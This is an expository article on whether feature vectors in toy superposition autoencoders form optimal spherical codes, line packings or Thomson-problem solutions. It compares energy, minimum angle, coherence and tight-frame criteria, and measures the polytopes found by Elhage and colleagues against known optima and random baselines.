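# Whether trained networks reach optimal spherical codes and subspace packings

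## Features as vectors and four ways to judge how well they are spread

A layer of a neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, its activations. A layer with 30 neurons produces 30 of them, so every input becomes a point in a 30-dimensional space. Researchers who study what networks have learned look for features, meaning properties of the input that a network represents: a curve at a certain angle in an image, say, or whether a word is singular or plural. In the simplest account each feature has its own direction in the space, and the activation vector is the sum of those directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. (Some features appear to fill a plane or a larger subspace instead, and they need a geometry of their own.)

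At most 30 directions in a 30-dimensional space can be mutually perpendicular. A network can still represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, but some features then interfere with each other. When two feature vectors are not perpendicular, a readout along one also picks up some of the other, in proportion to their inner product.

A network with n features in d dimensions, where n is larger than d, has to represent them with vectors that cannot all be orthogonal. Problems of this kind are old. J. J. Thomson wrote in 1897 about how equal particles settle into equilibrium under their mutual forces, and for some values of n and d mathematicians have proved which arrangement is best. Small trained networks have produced pentagons and tetrahedra that resemble those known answers. Whether they are optimal depends on the criterion, and the usual criteria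 already give different answers for four vectors in a plane.

### The toy autoencoder

The standard small example comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, work done mostly at the AI company Anthropic. Their network receives a list x of n feature values and has to reproduce the list after squeezing it through d numbers. Each feature value is zero with some high probability and otherwise falls uniformly between 0 and 1. A matrix W with d rows and n columns computes the squeezed version, h = Wx. The transpose of the same matrix maps h back to n numbers, the network adds a bias b, and a ReLU replaces every negative number with zero:

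x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training adjusts W and b to minimize the squared difference between x and x′, optionally weighting each feature by its importance.

If feature i alone is on, with value 1, then h is the i-th column of W. The columns W₁, …, Wₙ are therefore the feature vectors, and they can be read directly from W, whereas in a language model they would have to be found. The Gram matrix G = WᵀW contains their inner products. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the vectors, and its other entries are the interference between them. G alone would reconstruct every input perfectly only if it were the identity matrix, but the identity has rank n and G has rank at most d. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, therefore treat G as a low-rank approximation to the identity. Rotating all the vectors together leaves G unchanged,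 so any question about the shape of the arrangement can be expressed in terms of G.

When feature i has value t and all other features are zero, the output for any other feature j is ReLU(t⟨Wⱼ, Wᵢ⟩ + bⱼ), which should be zero. With zero bias, a positive inner product produces an error, but a negative one does not, because the ReLU sets negative inputs to zero. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive errors, though it reduces the outputs of active features too.

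That asymmetry makes superposition worthwhile here. Elhage and colleagues note that without the ReLU, representing more than d features is never worthwhile. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work out the smallest case with the ReLU. Two features share one dimension, with vectors 1 and −1, and each is on (value 1) independently with probability p. The ReLU readout is right unless both are on, when they cancel, h is zero, and both are read as zero. The expected squared error is therefore 2p². Giving the whole dimension to one feature and always reading the other as zero gives an expected squared error of p. Sharing gives a lower error whenever p is below one half, and a much lower one when features are rare. The best linear readout of h recovers only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

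The underlying problem is still collisions, where different combinations of features land on the same point. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give the example of red, green and blue at 120 degrees to each other in a plane. Equal amounts of all three colours cancel, so a dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the same point as a salmon with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3). The ambiguity disappears if no more than two colours are ever present.

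### Least energy and the largest smallest angle

Suppose from here on that every feature vector has length 1, so that each is a point on the unit sphere. One way to spread points on a sphere is to treat them as equal electric charges and let them repel. The Thomson problem asks for the arrangement of n points whose total Coulomb energy, the sum of the inverse distances over all pairs, is least. Hardin and Saff, in *Addendum to Minimal Riesz energy point configurations for rectifiable d-dimensional manifolds*, place it in a family with one energy for each exponent s > 0:

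E(s) = Σ 1/|wᵢ − wⱼ|ˢ, summed over i ≠ j

On the ordinary sphere, s = 1 gives the Thomson problem. Raising s makes close pairs matter more. Halving a distance doubles its term when s is 1 and multiplies it by 1,024 when s is 10. As s goes to infinity, only the closest pair counts, and the problem becomes maximizing the smallest distance, or equivalently the smallest angle, between points. This is the Tammes problem, and its solution is an optimal spherical code.

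A few arrangements minimize the energy whatever the exponent. Cohn and Kumar, in *Universally optimal distribution of points on spheres*, called a set of points universally optimal if it has the least energy for every potential in a wide class that includes all the inverse powers. Ballinger, Blekherman and colleagues (2008), in *Experimental study of energy-minimizing point configurations on spheres*, list the known cases. They include every regular polygon in the plane, the simplex in any dimension (up to d + 1 points, all equally far apart), and the cross polytope in any dimension (2d points, at plus and minus each axis). On the ordinary sphere, the full list is a single point, a pair of opposite points, an equilateral triangle, the tetrahedron, the octahedron and the icosahedron. Any universally optimal set is also an optimal spherical code, because a set of the same size with a larger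 minimum distance would have lower energy once the exponent s was large enough.

For other numbers of points, the best arrangement can depend on which energy is used. *Mesh ratios for best-packing and limits of minimal energy configurations* (2012) discusses the standard example, five points on the ordinary sphere. A triangular bipyramid, with two poles and an equilateral triangle on the equator, has the least energy at s = 1 and s = 2, which Schwartz proved with computer assistance in a 67-page manuscript. Numerical work indicates that above s ≈ 21.1 the bipyramid is not even a local minimum, and a pyramid on a square base has the least energy instead. The largest possible smallest angle is 90 degrees, and infinitely many arrangements reach it, including the bipyramid. A network that arranged five features as a bipyramid would therefore solve the Thomson problem and be an optimal spherical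 code, but its arrangement would have more energy than the square pyramid for large enough s.

### Lines, overlap and evenness

Energy and smallest angle both treat opposite vectors as ideally placed, as far apart as two points on a sphere can get. If a feature's sign carries no information about which feature it is, opposite vectors are the worst possible pair, because they span the same line. The quantity to make small is then the coherence, the largest absolute inner product between two different vectors:

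μ = max |⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩|, over i ≠ j

Strohmer and Heath point out in *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication* that minimising coherence is the same as placing n lines through the origin so that the smallest angle between any two is as large as possible. A solution is an optimal line packing, known in frame theory as a Grassmannian frame.

A packing of n lines is also a spherical code of 2n points in which every point has its opposite. This extra condition usually reduces the smallest angle between points. Conway, Hardin and Sloane (1996), in *Packing Lines, Planes, etc*, compared the best known arrangements with and without the condition on the ordinary sphere, for 2 to 55 lines. The best four lines are the diagonals of a cube, 70.53 degrees apart, whereas eight points that need not come in opposite pairs can be at least 74.86 degrees apart. The two problems gave the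 same answer only for 6 points (the octahedron) and 12 points (the icosahedron).

The last standard ignores individual pairs and asks whether the vectors as a whole favour some directions over others. A tight frame does not. The sum of its outer products is a multiple of the identity, which for unit vectors must be

Σ wᵢwᵢᵀ = (n/d) I

In other words, the squared lengths of the vectors' projections onto any line through the origin add up to n/d.

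Evenness and overlap meet in the Welch bound, whose proof is short enough to give. The Gram matrix of n unit vectors has n ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most d of them are nonzero. The squared entries of G add up to the same total as its squared eigenvalues. With the sum held at n, that total is smallest when all d eigenvalues equal n/d, which is the tight-frame condition, and its value is then n²/d. Taking away the n ones on the diagonal leaves

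Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩² ≥ n(n − d)/d, summed over ordered pairs i ≠ j

There are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, and the largest squared overlap cannot be below the average one, so

μ ≥ √[(n − d) / (d(n − 1))]

The inequality for the sum is an equality for every tight frame. The inequality for μ is an equality only when the frame is tight and all the absolute overlaps are equal. A set that meets both conditions is called an equiangular tight frame, and it is an optimal line packing because it meets the bound. The three colour vectors at 120 degrees form one, since every overlap is −1/2 and the Welch bound is 1/2. Meeting a bound is the most common way to show that a packing is optimal, according to *Game of Sloanes* (2019), which announced an online table of packings in complex space. Where no arrangement meets a known bound, "optimal" often means the best arrangement anyone has found.

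Equiangular tight frames are rare. *Tables of the existence of equiangular tight frames* (Fickus and Mixon, 2015) collects the conditions for real vectors. The number of vectors n cannot exceed d(d + 1)/2, the dimension of the space of symmetric d × d matrices, because the vectors' outer products must be linearly independent. When n = d + 1, the regular simplex is always an equiangular tight frame. When n > d + 1 and n ≠ 2d, both √[d(n − 1)/(n − d)] and √[(n − d)(n − 1)/d] must be odd integers. When n = 2d, d must be odd and 2d − 1 must be a sum of two squares.

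These requirements exclude most pairs of numbers. Elhage and colleagues ran one of their main experiments with 400 features in 30 dimensions. That is under the ceiling of 465, but the first square root is about 5.69, which is not an integer, so 400 unit vectors in 30 dimensions cannot meet the Welch bound. Even when a pair meets all the conditions, the frame may not exist, as mathematicians have since proved for 76 vectors in 19 dimensions. Casazza, Campbell and Tran (2022) report in *The core of a Grassmannian frame* that frames reaching the ceiling are known only in dimensions 2, 3, 7 and 23. Above the ceiling of d(d + 1)/2 vectors, they replace the Welch bound with the orthoplex bound, under which coherence is at least 1/√d.

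When no equiangular tight frame exists, the arrangement with the lowest coherence may not be the most even. In three dimensions, the lowest coherence for five lines is 1/√5 ≈ 0.447, achieved by five of the six diagonals of an icosahedron, which are 63.43 degrees apart. The Welch bound for five lines, 1/√6 ≈ 0.408, cannot be reached. Getzelman, Leonhard and Paulsen (2015), in *Correlation Minimizing Frames in Small Dimensions*, proved that this packing is not a tight frame, and that the lowest coherence for a tight frame of five vectors is 0.539, with a minimum angle of 57.36 degrees. Anyone scoring a network with five features in three dimensions therefore has to choose between evenness and low coherence, because no arrangement is best on both.

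### Four vectors in a plane

That conflict disappears in the plane, where four vectors are enough to show how the standards differ. They can form a square, with vectors at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, or a fan, with vectors at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees.

In the square, neighbours are perpendicular and opposite vectors have inner product −1. In the fan, vectors 45 degrees apart have inner product 0.707, those 90 degrees apart have 0, and the outermost pair, 135 degrees apart, has −0.707.

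| Standard | Best possible for four | Square | Fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coulomb energy (sum of inverse distances over the six pairs) | 3.83 | 3.83 | 5.88 |
| Smallest angle between two vectors | 90° | 90° | 45° |
| Coherence | 0.707 | 1 | 0.707 |
| Squared overlaps, summed over ordered pairs | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The square is a regular polygon, so it has the lowest energy for every inverse power and the largest minimum angle of any four points on the circle. As a set of lines, it is the worst possible packing, because it has only two distinct lines, each shared by two opposite vectors. The fan has four lines evenly spaced around the half-circle. Four vectors in the plane cannot reach the Welch bound of 0.577, because an equiangular tight frame there has at most three vectors. The orthoplex bound of 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 applies instead. The fan meets this bound, so it is an optimal line packing.

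The fan and the square are both tight. The fan consists of two perpendicular pairs, one turned 45 degrees from the other, and the square consists of one perpendicular pair and its negatives, so in each case the outer products add up to twice the identity. The squared overlaps total 4 in both, which is the minimum, n(n − d)/d = 4 × 2/2. This total comes from four ordered pairs with squared overlap 1 in the square and eight with squared overlap 1/2 in the fan.

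Evenness alone is a weak test, weaker than the tie between the two shapes suggests. If two vectors point at 0 degrees and two at 90, the features coincide in pairs and no readout can tell the members of a pair apart, but the squared overlaps still total 4 and the frame is still tight.

### How the readout decides

Which of the four standards is right depends on how the network reads its features back and on which values the features can take, because these determine how harmful an overlap is.

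Shi and colleagues show that when the readout is linear (WᵀWx, with no ReLU or bias) and the features are uncorrelated with mean zero and equal variance, the expected squared error is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of G − I. For unit vectors, this sum is the total squared overlap, so the optimal arrangements are exactly the tight frames. The loss is therefore the same for the square, the fan and the two coinciding pairs. Elhage and colleagues point out that this loss adds up the squares of the overlaps while coherence takes the largest overlap, so they are two norms of the same list.

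Put the ReLU back, let the features be nonnegative, and let them be so rare that inputs with one active feature dominate the loss. With unit vectors and zero bias, the only errors left come from positive overlaps, and the loss is proportional to

Σ ReLU(⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩)², summed over i ≠ j

This is zero for the square and 3 for the fan, since six of the fan's eight nonzero overlaps are positive. The square should therefore work much better for a network of this kind, even though the fan has lower coherence and both have the same total squared overlap.

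Elhage and colleagues call this a generalised Thomson problem with "a slightly unusual energy function", and the difference matters for any claim of optimality. Coulomb repulsion pushes two points apart until they are opposite, whereas this energy is zero once they are at least 90 degrees apart. Three vectors at 0, 90 and 180 degrees therefore have zero energy, as does an equilateral triangle, but only the triangle solves the Thomson or the Tammes problem. More generally, up to 2d vectors in d dimensions can avoid positive overlap, often in many different ways.

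Inputs with two active features can break such ties. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove an exact criterion for a simpler task, in which every feature is either 0 or 1 and the readout only has to identify which ones are on. If at most a features are on at once, a suitable bias exists exactly when, for every feature, its a largest positive overlaps plus the sizes of its a − 1 largest negative overlaps total less than its own squared length. Negative overlaps don't count when a = 1, as in the sum above, but one of them counts when a = 2. The equilateral triangle then scores 0 + 1/2, which is below 1, and passes. The vectors at 0, 90 and 180 degrees score 0 + 1 and fail, because the opposite pair cancels whenever both of its features are on. The square fails at a = 2 for the same reason, so negative overlap is harmless to a ReLU only when the features involved rarely appear together.

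The answer changes again when features can be positive or negative. In the square, a value of −1 on the feature at 0 degrees gives the same hidden vector as +1 on the feature at 180 degrees, so no readout can distinguish the two. In the fan, a single active feature of either sign points in one of eight directions, all at least 45 degrees apart. Vectors for signed features therefore have to be packed as lines. Coherence also limits interference in a linear readout. Shi and colleagues state that if at most *a* features are nonzero, with values between −1 and 1, the interference in any one output is at most *a* times μ.

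A trained arrangement can therefore be optimal by one standard and poor by another, and its score means little without the score of random vectors for comparison. Random vectors do well by some standards and badly by others. Two independent random unit vectors in d dimensions have an average squared inner product of 1/d, so n of them have an expected total squared overlap of n(n − 1)/d, against a minimum of n(n − d)/d. For four vectors in a plane, that is 6 against 4. For 400 vectors in 30 dimensions, it is 5,320 against 4,933, so random vectors come within 8% of the minimum, which a tight frame reaches. They do much worse on smallest angle. The closest pair among four random directions in a plane is only 22.5 degrees apart on average, compared with 90 degrees for the square. For four random lines, the average is 11.25 degrees, compared with 45 degrees for the fan.

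For each trained network, we need to ask which standard is relevant given its loss and readout, how close its vectors come to the best known value under that standard, and whether the same number of random vectors in the same dimension would have come as close.

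## How often gradient descent solves the sphere problem itself

Gradient descent can be run on the sphere problem directly, with no network and no data. It starts with n random points on a sphere and computes the force that the others exert on each one. It then moves every point a small step along the part of its force that lies in the surface, rescales it to length 1, and repeats until the points stop moving. If this method regularly misses the best arrangement, a network that misses it may only have had the same difficulty.

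On the ordinary sphere, gradient descent's success rate depends heavily on the number of points, n. With a dozen points it practically always succeeds, and with 150 it succeeds often enough that running it repeatedly is enough. With a thousand, nobody can say whether it has succeeded, because nobody knows the best arrangement.

### Where there is a proof

As of late 2026, mathematicians have solved the Thomson problem for 2 to 8 points and for 12. The table compares the smallest angle between any two points in each solution with the optimum for the Tammes problem, which is to make that angle as large as possible.

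| Points | Arrangement with least Coulomb energy | Its smallest angle | Largest possible smallest angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Opposite pair | 180° | 180° |
| 3 | Equilateral triangle | 120° | 120° |
| 4 | Tetrahedron | 109.47° | 109.47° |
| 5 | Triangular bipyramid | 90° | 90° |
| 6 | Octahedron | 90° | 90° |
| 7 | Pentagonal bipyramid | 72° | 77.87° |
| 8 | Square antiprism | 71.69° | 74.86° |
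| 12 | Icosahedron | 63.43° | 63.43° |

The five-point case needed a computer-assisted proof, which Schwartz (2010) gave in *The 5-Electron case of Thomson's Problem*. The seven- and eight-point cases were solved only in the autumn of 2026, with AI doing much of the work. Kryvonos, Liehr and Taylor (2026), in *Energy minimization for eight points on the sphere*, proved that the best arrangement of eight points is two parallel squares, one turned 45 degrees relative to the other. They credit the main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and checked the proof in Lean, a language in which software can verify every step. Soon afterwards, ten AI agents run by the company Vals AI wrote a 17,895-line Lean proof for seven points in about fifteen hours, according to WATTBA's Dutch report *Tien AI-agents leveren in vijftien uur een computerbewijs voor een puzzel* (2026). In November, Shen (2026) gave another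 proof for seven points in *On the Seven-particle Clusters of Lennard-Jones and Thomson*.

Numerical searches had suggested these shapes for decades, but proving them optimal meant ruling out infinitely many alternatives. The usual method is to find a lower bound on the energy and show that the candidate meets it exactly. WATTBA explains that, for seven points, a bound based only on pairs of points is about 0.4% too low because it allows lists of distances that no seven points on a sphere can have. Using triples of points rules out many of these lists.

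The Tammes problem has more solved cases, namely 24 points and every number up to 14. Schütte and van der Waerden proved the cases from 5 to 9, according to *Bounding the density of spherical polygon packings* (2026). Musin and Tarasov proved the case of 13 in *The strong thirteen spheres problem* (2010), using a computer to enumerate the possible contact patterns.

Seven is the smallest number of points for which no arrangement solves both the Tammes and Thomson problems. For eight points, both solutions are square antiprisms, but the Tammes one is flatter, and its Coulomb energy is only 0.25% above the minimum. A network with eight features in three dimensions could end up close to either arrangement, and its loss would be nearly the same.

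### Universal optimality

The arrangements of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 points in the table are universally optimal. Cohn and Kumar define universal optimality using all completely monotonic potentials. These potentials decrease at a slowing rate as the squared distance grows, and their higher derivatives continue to alternate in sign. They include inverse powers and decaying exponentials.

Cohn and Kumar's main theorem is that an arrangement with m different distances between its points is universally optimal if every polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 has the same average over the points as over the whole sphere. The icosahedron has three distances and meets this condition, since the averages agree up to degree 5. The cube also has three distances, but its averages agree only up to degree 3. It is not optimal for eight charges either, since it has 0.33% more Coulomb energy than the antiprism.

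The proof replaces the potential with a polynomial that never exceeds it and equals it at the distances that occur in the arrangement. For these arrangements, information about pairs of points is enough to show that no other set of points has less energy under the polynomial.

The known universally optimal sets are the regular polygons, simplices, cross polytopes, one infinite family due to Cameron, Goethals and Seidel, and several isolated sets. The infinite family has a member for each prime power, starting with 27 points in six dimensions and 112 in 21. The isolated sets include 16 points in five dimensions, 56 in seven, 240 in eight and 196,560 in 24, as well as the 120 vertices of the 600-cell in four dimensions, which needed a separate proof. Ballinger and colleagues searched for more by computer and found two candidates, 40 points in ten dimensions and 64 in fourteen. Their experiments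 suggest there are no others with 64 points or fewer. Some very symmetric sets aren't universally optimal, such as the 24 vertices of the 24-cell in four dimensions, even though they are an optimal spherical code.

If a network's loss acted on unit vectors like a completely monotonic repulsion, universal optimality would guarantee that its global minimum had the same shape whatever the exact formula. The ReLU energy for rare nonnegative features lies outside this guarantee, because it is zero for all angles beyond 90 degrees and a nonconstant completely monotonic potential has no flat stretches.

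For five points, the best shape depends on the exponent s. It changes from a triangular bipyramid to a square pyramid at s ≈ 15.05, according to later work by Schwartz that Kryvonos and colleagues summarise. The bipyramid remains a local minimum until s ≈ 21.1, so between those values descent can get stuck in the bipyramid even though the square pyramid has less energy. For eight points, an antiprism has the least energy for every inverse power, and its height depends on the exponent. Cohn and Woo had conjectured that some antiprism would be best for every completely monotonic potential, but Kryvonos and colleagues found potentials for which no antiprism is best.

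Larger sets of points can shift even more when the potential changes. *Packing, coding, and ground states* (2016) compares the best-known Coulomb arrangements of 43 and 44 points. Under a slight change in the potential, the 44 points move within a one-parameter family, and the 43 points move within a family of 21 parameters. A network with 43 features in three dimensions could therefore differ visibly from the Thomson solution and still be optimal for a slightly different energy.

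### Best-known arrangements

In all other cases, "optimal" means the best configuration found so far. Henry Cohn's online table of spherical codes lists the best known sets of up to 1,024 points in 3 to 32 dimensions. For large Thomson problems, the reference is the Cambridge Cluster Database, which has 53 Coulomb entries ranging from 512 to 9,913 points.

Researchers are still improving these records. *New spherical codes by tuning an annealing solver* (2026) appeared in October. In August, Wesley's *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (2026) reported that AI agents had found new sets of 604 points in eleven dimensions with every pair at least 60 degrees apart. In *Efficient Searches for Low-Energy Structures in Clusters with Thousands of Particles*, Amore and Wales (2026) lowered many of the record energies for large Thomson problems by adding and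 removing points one at a time, using a good arrangement of one size as the starting point for the next.

Some of those new values were beaten within weeks. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Improvements to Best-Known Thomson-Problem Configurations*, started from the database's arrangements and used a search that Anthropic's Claude wrote and ran under their direction. The search repeatedly disturbs a small patch of points, lets all the points relax, and then keeps or rejects the result. It lowered the energy for 912, 1,382 and 2,502 points by 0.0036, 0.011 and 0.061, or roughly one part in a hundred million.

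At 912 points, one of five new runs found a lower energy than the previous record, even though two different methods had reached that record, which had seemed good evidence that it was the minimum. The other four runs didn't improve on the record, and neither did any of the 15 runs at 900, 920 and 932 points. Records below about 300 points look much less likely to be beaten. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that evolves programs, reproduced the best-known energies there but didn't improve them.

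Two other "records" from the same search were false. The database's arrangements for 3,552 and 5,872 points had not fully converged, and further descent lowered their energies by a little over 0.00001 while barely moving the points. The search results had been refined further than the database arrangements they were compared with. It is easy to make the same mistake with networks by comparing vectors from a training run that stopped early with an optimum computed to ten decimal places.

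### How many places there are to get stuck

Gradient descent stops at any local minimum, so its success depends on how many there are and how often random starts lead to the best one. Numerical surveys have found only one local minimum for each number of points up to 15, so descent succeeds in these cases. Two minima first appear at 16 points.

After that the number grows exponentially. Amore, Figueroa and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the energy landscape of the Thomson problem*, searched every size up to 150 points, with several million trials for each of the larger ones. Besides random starts, they shook known minima and added or removed single points. They found 153 local minima for 112 points, where an earlier survey had found 60, and 8,356 for 147. Their fit for larger n is

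number of local minima ≈ 0.00017 × e^(0.1206 n)

which doubles about every six points and gives 1.5 × 10¹⁷ at n = 400. The range of energies that these minima occupy grows only about linearly, so the gaps between them have to shrink. Extrapolated to 400 points, the average gap is about 4 × 10⁻¹³, too small for ordinary double-precision arithmetic to resolve. *Exploring the energy landscape of the logarithmic potential* (2025) likewise describes exponential growth in the number of minima when the energy is logarithmic.

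Despite the many local minima at 150 points, gradient descent from random starts reaches the two lowest very often. Amore and colleagues ran it from a million random starts and found only about half of the distinct minima they knew of, so the good minima attract far more starting points than an equal share.

Mehta, Chen and colleagues (2016) offer a partial explanation in *Kinetic Transition Networks for the Thomson Problem and Smale's 7th Problem*. They mapped the minima and the passes connecting them for seven numbers of points between 132 and 150. Each landscape was a single funnel, and only a few passes separated a randomly chosen minimum from the lowest one. But Amore and colleagues note that the best arrangements known change character above about 400 points, where the landscape may have several funnels.

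Even getting reliably close to the optimum is an open problem. Smale's seventh problem asks for an algorithm that places n points so that their logarithmic energy exceeds the minimum by at most a constant times ln n. *A Linear-Time Construction on S² Achieving a Sublinear Energy Gap* (2026) reports tests with up to 84,410 points, in which the gap grows roughly as n^(2/3), slower than n but much faster than ln n.

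### What a small gap can hide

Two of the arrangements that Amore and colleagues found for 104 points have energies of 4,823.1306675 and 4,823.1306684. One has twelve points with five neighbours each, while the other has thirteen such points and one with seven neighbours. When the points are paired by their individual energies, the absolute differences add up to 1.73, nearly two million times the gap between the totals, because the positive and negative differences almost cancel in the totals. Arrangements with nearly equal energies can also be nearly identical, as the closest pair at 114 points is, so total energy alone isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

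For seven points, at least, Shen bounds how much an arrangement with a given excess energy can differ from the pentagonal bipyramid. Within a region around the bipyramid, the squared differences between the arrangement's 21 squared distances and the bipyramid's add up to at most 4,000 times the excess energy. An excess of one millionth therefore limits the sum to 0.004, which leaves little room for a different shape, but an excess of one thousandth limits it only to 4, which is a weak restriction.

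Percentages of the minimum are also misleading because random arrangements come closer to the minimum, in percentage terms, as the number of points grows. On the ordinary sphere, the average inverse distance between two random points is 1, so n random points have an expected energy of n(n − 1)/2. With 8 points that is 28, or 42% above the minimum of 19.68. With 912 points it is 415,416, only 3.7% above the database value. An arrangement 4% above the best energy would therefore be very good for 8 points but no better than chance for 912.

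More dimensions make this worse. Take the 400 features in 30 dimensions of Elhage and colleagues' experiment, and suppose the vectors have unit length. Two vectors with inner product t have inverse distance (2 − 2t)^(−1/2), which is never less than

(1 + t/2 + 3t²/8 + 5t³/16)/√2

Summed over all ordered pairs, including each vector with itself, the t terms and the t³ terms are each at least zero, and the Welch bound sets a minimum for the sum of the t² terms. The average inverse distance between different vectors is therefore at least 0.714. Random vectors average 0.717, so they are already within 0.4% of the minimum, whatever the best arrangement is.

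The smallest angle separates good arrangements from random ones much more clearly, but its largest possible value is usually unknown. Rankin solved the spherical-code problem for up to 2d points in any dimension d. The simplex is best for d + 1 points, and from d + 2 to 2d points the largest possible smallest angle is 90 degrees. In 30 dimensions, the optimum is therefore known for up to 60 vectors. For 400 vectors, Cohn's table lists a best-known code. A network with a smaller minimum angle than that code cannot be optimal, but one that matches it might not be optimal either.

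## The polytopes of the 2022 toy model against the known optima

On an ordinary sphere, gradient descent finds the best arrangement of a dozen repelling points practically every time. Elhage and colleagues used it on a less constrained problem in their main experiment. Their autoencoder had to represent 400 equally important and equally rare features in 30 dimensions. The feature vectors could have any length and the biases any value, and training could drop a feature by shrinking its vector to zero. Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity S, the probability that a feature is zero on a given input, and examined the resulting arrangements.

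The first measure was dimensions per feature, or 30 divided by the summed squared lengths of all 400 vectors. A represented feature has a squared length near 1 and a dropped one near 0, so the sum is roughly the number of represented features. As features became rarer, the ratio fell, with plateaus at 1 and, over a wide range of sparsity, at 1/2. At 1/2, the features were in pairs, with each vector the negative of its partner.

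### Feature dimensionality

To see what individual features were doing, they defined the feature dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature perpendicular to all the others scores 1, a member of an opposite pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and a dropped feature scores 0. When they plotted the values feature by feature, the points gathered on a few lines, which they matched to shapes: 3/4 (tetrahedron), 2/3 (triangle), 1/2 (opposite pair), 2/5 (pentagon) and 3/8 (square antiprism). In a tight frame of n unit vectors the denominator is n/d for every feature, so every dimensionality is d/n, and all five fractions follow from that.

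Some features had dimensionalities of 2/3 and others 1/2, but none clustered at 3/5, the average for five vectors in three dimensions. This fits a triangular bipyramid, because the three vectors of its triangle share a plane and its two poles share the one dimension perpendicular to that plane.

The dimensionalities can never add up to more than the number of dimensions. Fred Zhang gives most of the reason in a comment published with the paper. In any direction, each vector contributes some share of all the vectors' squared projections. A vector's leverage score is its largest share in any direction, and leverage scores add up to the rank of W, which is at most the number of dimensions. A feature's dimensionality is its share in its own direction, so it cannot exceed the leverage score. According to Shi and colleagues, the total reaches the limit when the vectors form tight frames inside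 mutually orthogonal blocks. In 30 dimensions, at most 60 features can have dimensionality 1/2 and at most 80 can have 3/8. If all of a model's represented features had dimensionality 3/8, the model must have dropped at least 320 of the 400.

Random vectors would not produce such lines. Sixty random unit vectors in 30 dimensions have an average dimensionality of about 0.34, with about two thirds of the features between 0.30 and 0.38. But a line is better evidence that the vectors are evenly spread than that they form any particular shape. Four vectors in a plane all have dimensionality 1/2 whether they form a square or a fan, because both are tight frames. There is more evidence for the opposite pairs, since Elhage and colleagues inspected the vectors themselves.

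Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced the pattern, obtaining similar plots of feature dimensionality. Two of the original authors, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, later found that the structure often becomes cleaner when more features share the space and when training runs longer. But Elhage and colleagues wrote that the pattern seemed "too elegant to be true" and thought there was a good chance that it was at least partly specific to their toy model. Shi and colleagues add that the shapes change with the training objective and the statistics of the features.

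### From the loss to the Thomson problem

Several of these shapes solve the Thomson problem, and Elhage and colleagues gave a reason based on the loss. They split the expected loss by the number of active features. As S approaches 1, inputs with at most one active feature dominate. Inputs with none only penalise positive biases, so the explanation depends on the term for inputs with exactly one.

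For unit vectors and zero biases, that term is proportional to Σ max(0, wᵢ · wⱼ)² over i ≠ j, the sum of squared positive overlaps that separated the square from the fan. This sum is the interference loss, and on the same scale dropping a feature adds a loss of 1. Each ordered pair of random unit vectors contributes 1/(2d) on average, so the random baseline for n vectors is n(n − 1)/(2d).

| Dimensionality | Shape | Vectors and dimensions | Largest inner product | Interference cost | Random vectors |
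|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | Tetrahedron | 4 in 3 | −0.33 | 0 | 2 |
| 2/3 | Triangle | 3 in 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1/2 | Opposite pair | 2 in 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2/5 | Pentagon | 5 in 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 5 |
| 3/8 | Square antiprism (Thomson) | 8 in 3 | 0.31 | 2.05 | 9.33 |

The shapes have a far lower loss under the model's own objective than random arrangements do. The difference is larger in the full 30 dimensions, where sixty random unit vectors have an expected loss of 59, almost the same as dropping all sixty features, while thirty opposite pairs have zero loss.

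With 400 features, inputs average fewer than one active feature only if each feature is active in fewer than 1 in 400 inputs, and the experiment also covered much denser data. But Elhage and colleagues note that each feature interferes with only a few others. Two active features from different blocks do not interfere with each other, so the one-feature term can matter more than the number of active features suggests.

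### Ties up to twice the number of dimensions

The arrangements in the first three rows of the table have zero penalty, as do many others. By Rankin's bound, zero penalty is possible only up to n = 2d, because beyond that some pair of vectors must have a positive inner product.

*Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026) uses a classification of every arrangement whose largest cosine between two vectors is zero, for n between d + 2 and 2d. The vectors form mutually perpendicular groups. At least n − d of the groups each contain one more vector than the dimension of the group's span, and any remaining vectors are linearly independent.

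For five vectors in three dimensions, this largely fixes the structure but leaves the angles flexible. Two groups must each have one more vector than dimensions, and one of them must be an opposite pair on a line. The other three vectors lie in the plane perpendicular to that line, with neighbours at least 90 degrees apart. Three gaps of 120 degrees make the triangular bipyramid. Gaps of 90, 90 and 180 degrees make an octahedron with one corner missing, which is classified as two opposite pairs and one leftover vector. Intermediate gaps, such as 100, 120 and 140 degrees, also give zero loss. All of these are optimal spherical codes, but only the bipyramid solves the Thomson problem, with a Coulomb energy of 6.47 against 6.66 for the octahedron with a missing corner.

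Inputs with two active features break the tie against the Thomson solution, the bipyramid. If the two features have unit vectors with inner product −c and values uniform between 0 and 1, the expected squared error is (2c² − c³)/3. Summed over the ten pairs, this is 0.708 for the bipyramid and 0.667 for the octahedron with a missing corner. When features are very rare, unit vectors and zero biases are optimal for these five features up to small corrections, so the octahedron with a missing corner has the lower loss. The exact criterion of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, for features that are either on or off, gave the opposite ranking for the same two sets of three vectors in a plane, but it tests whether identification always succeeds rather than measuring average error. Elhage and colleagues nevertheless found features with dimensionality 2/3, so their triangles probably arose partly from denser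 inputs or from competition with the many other features.

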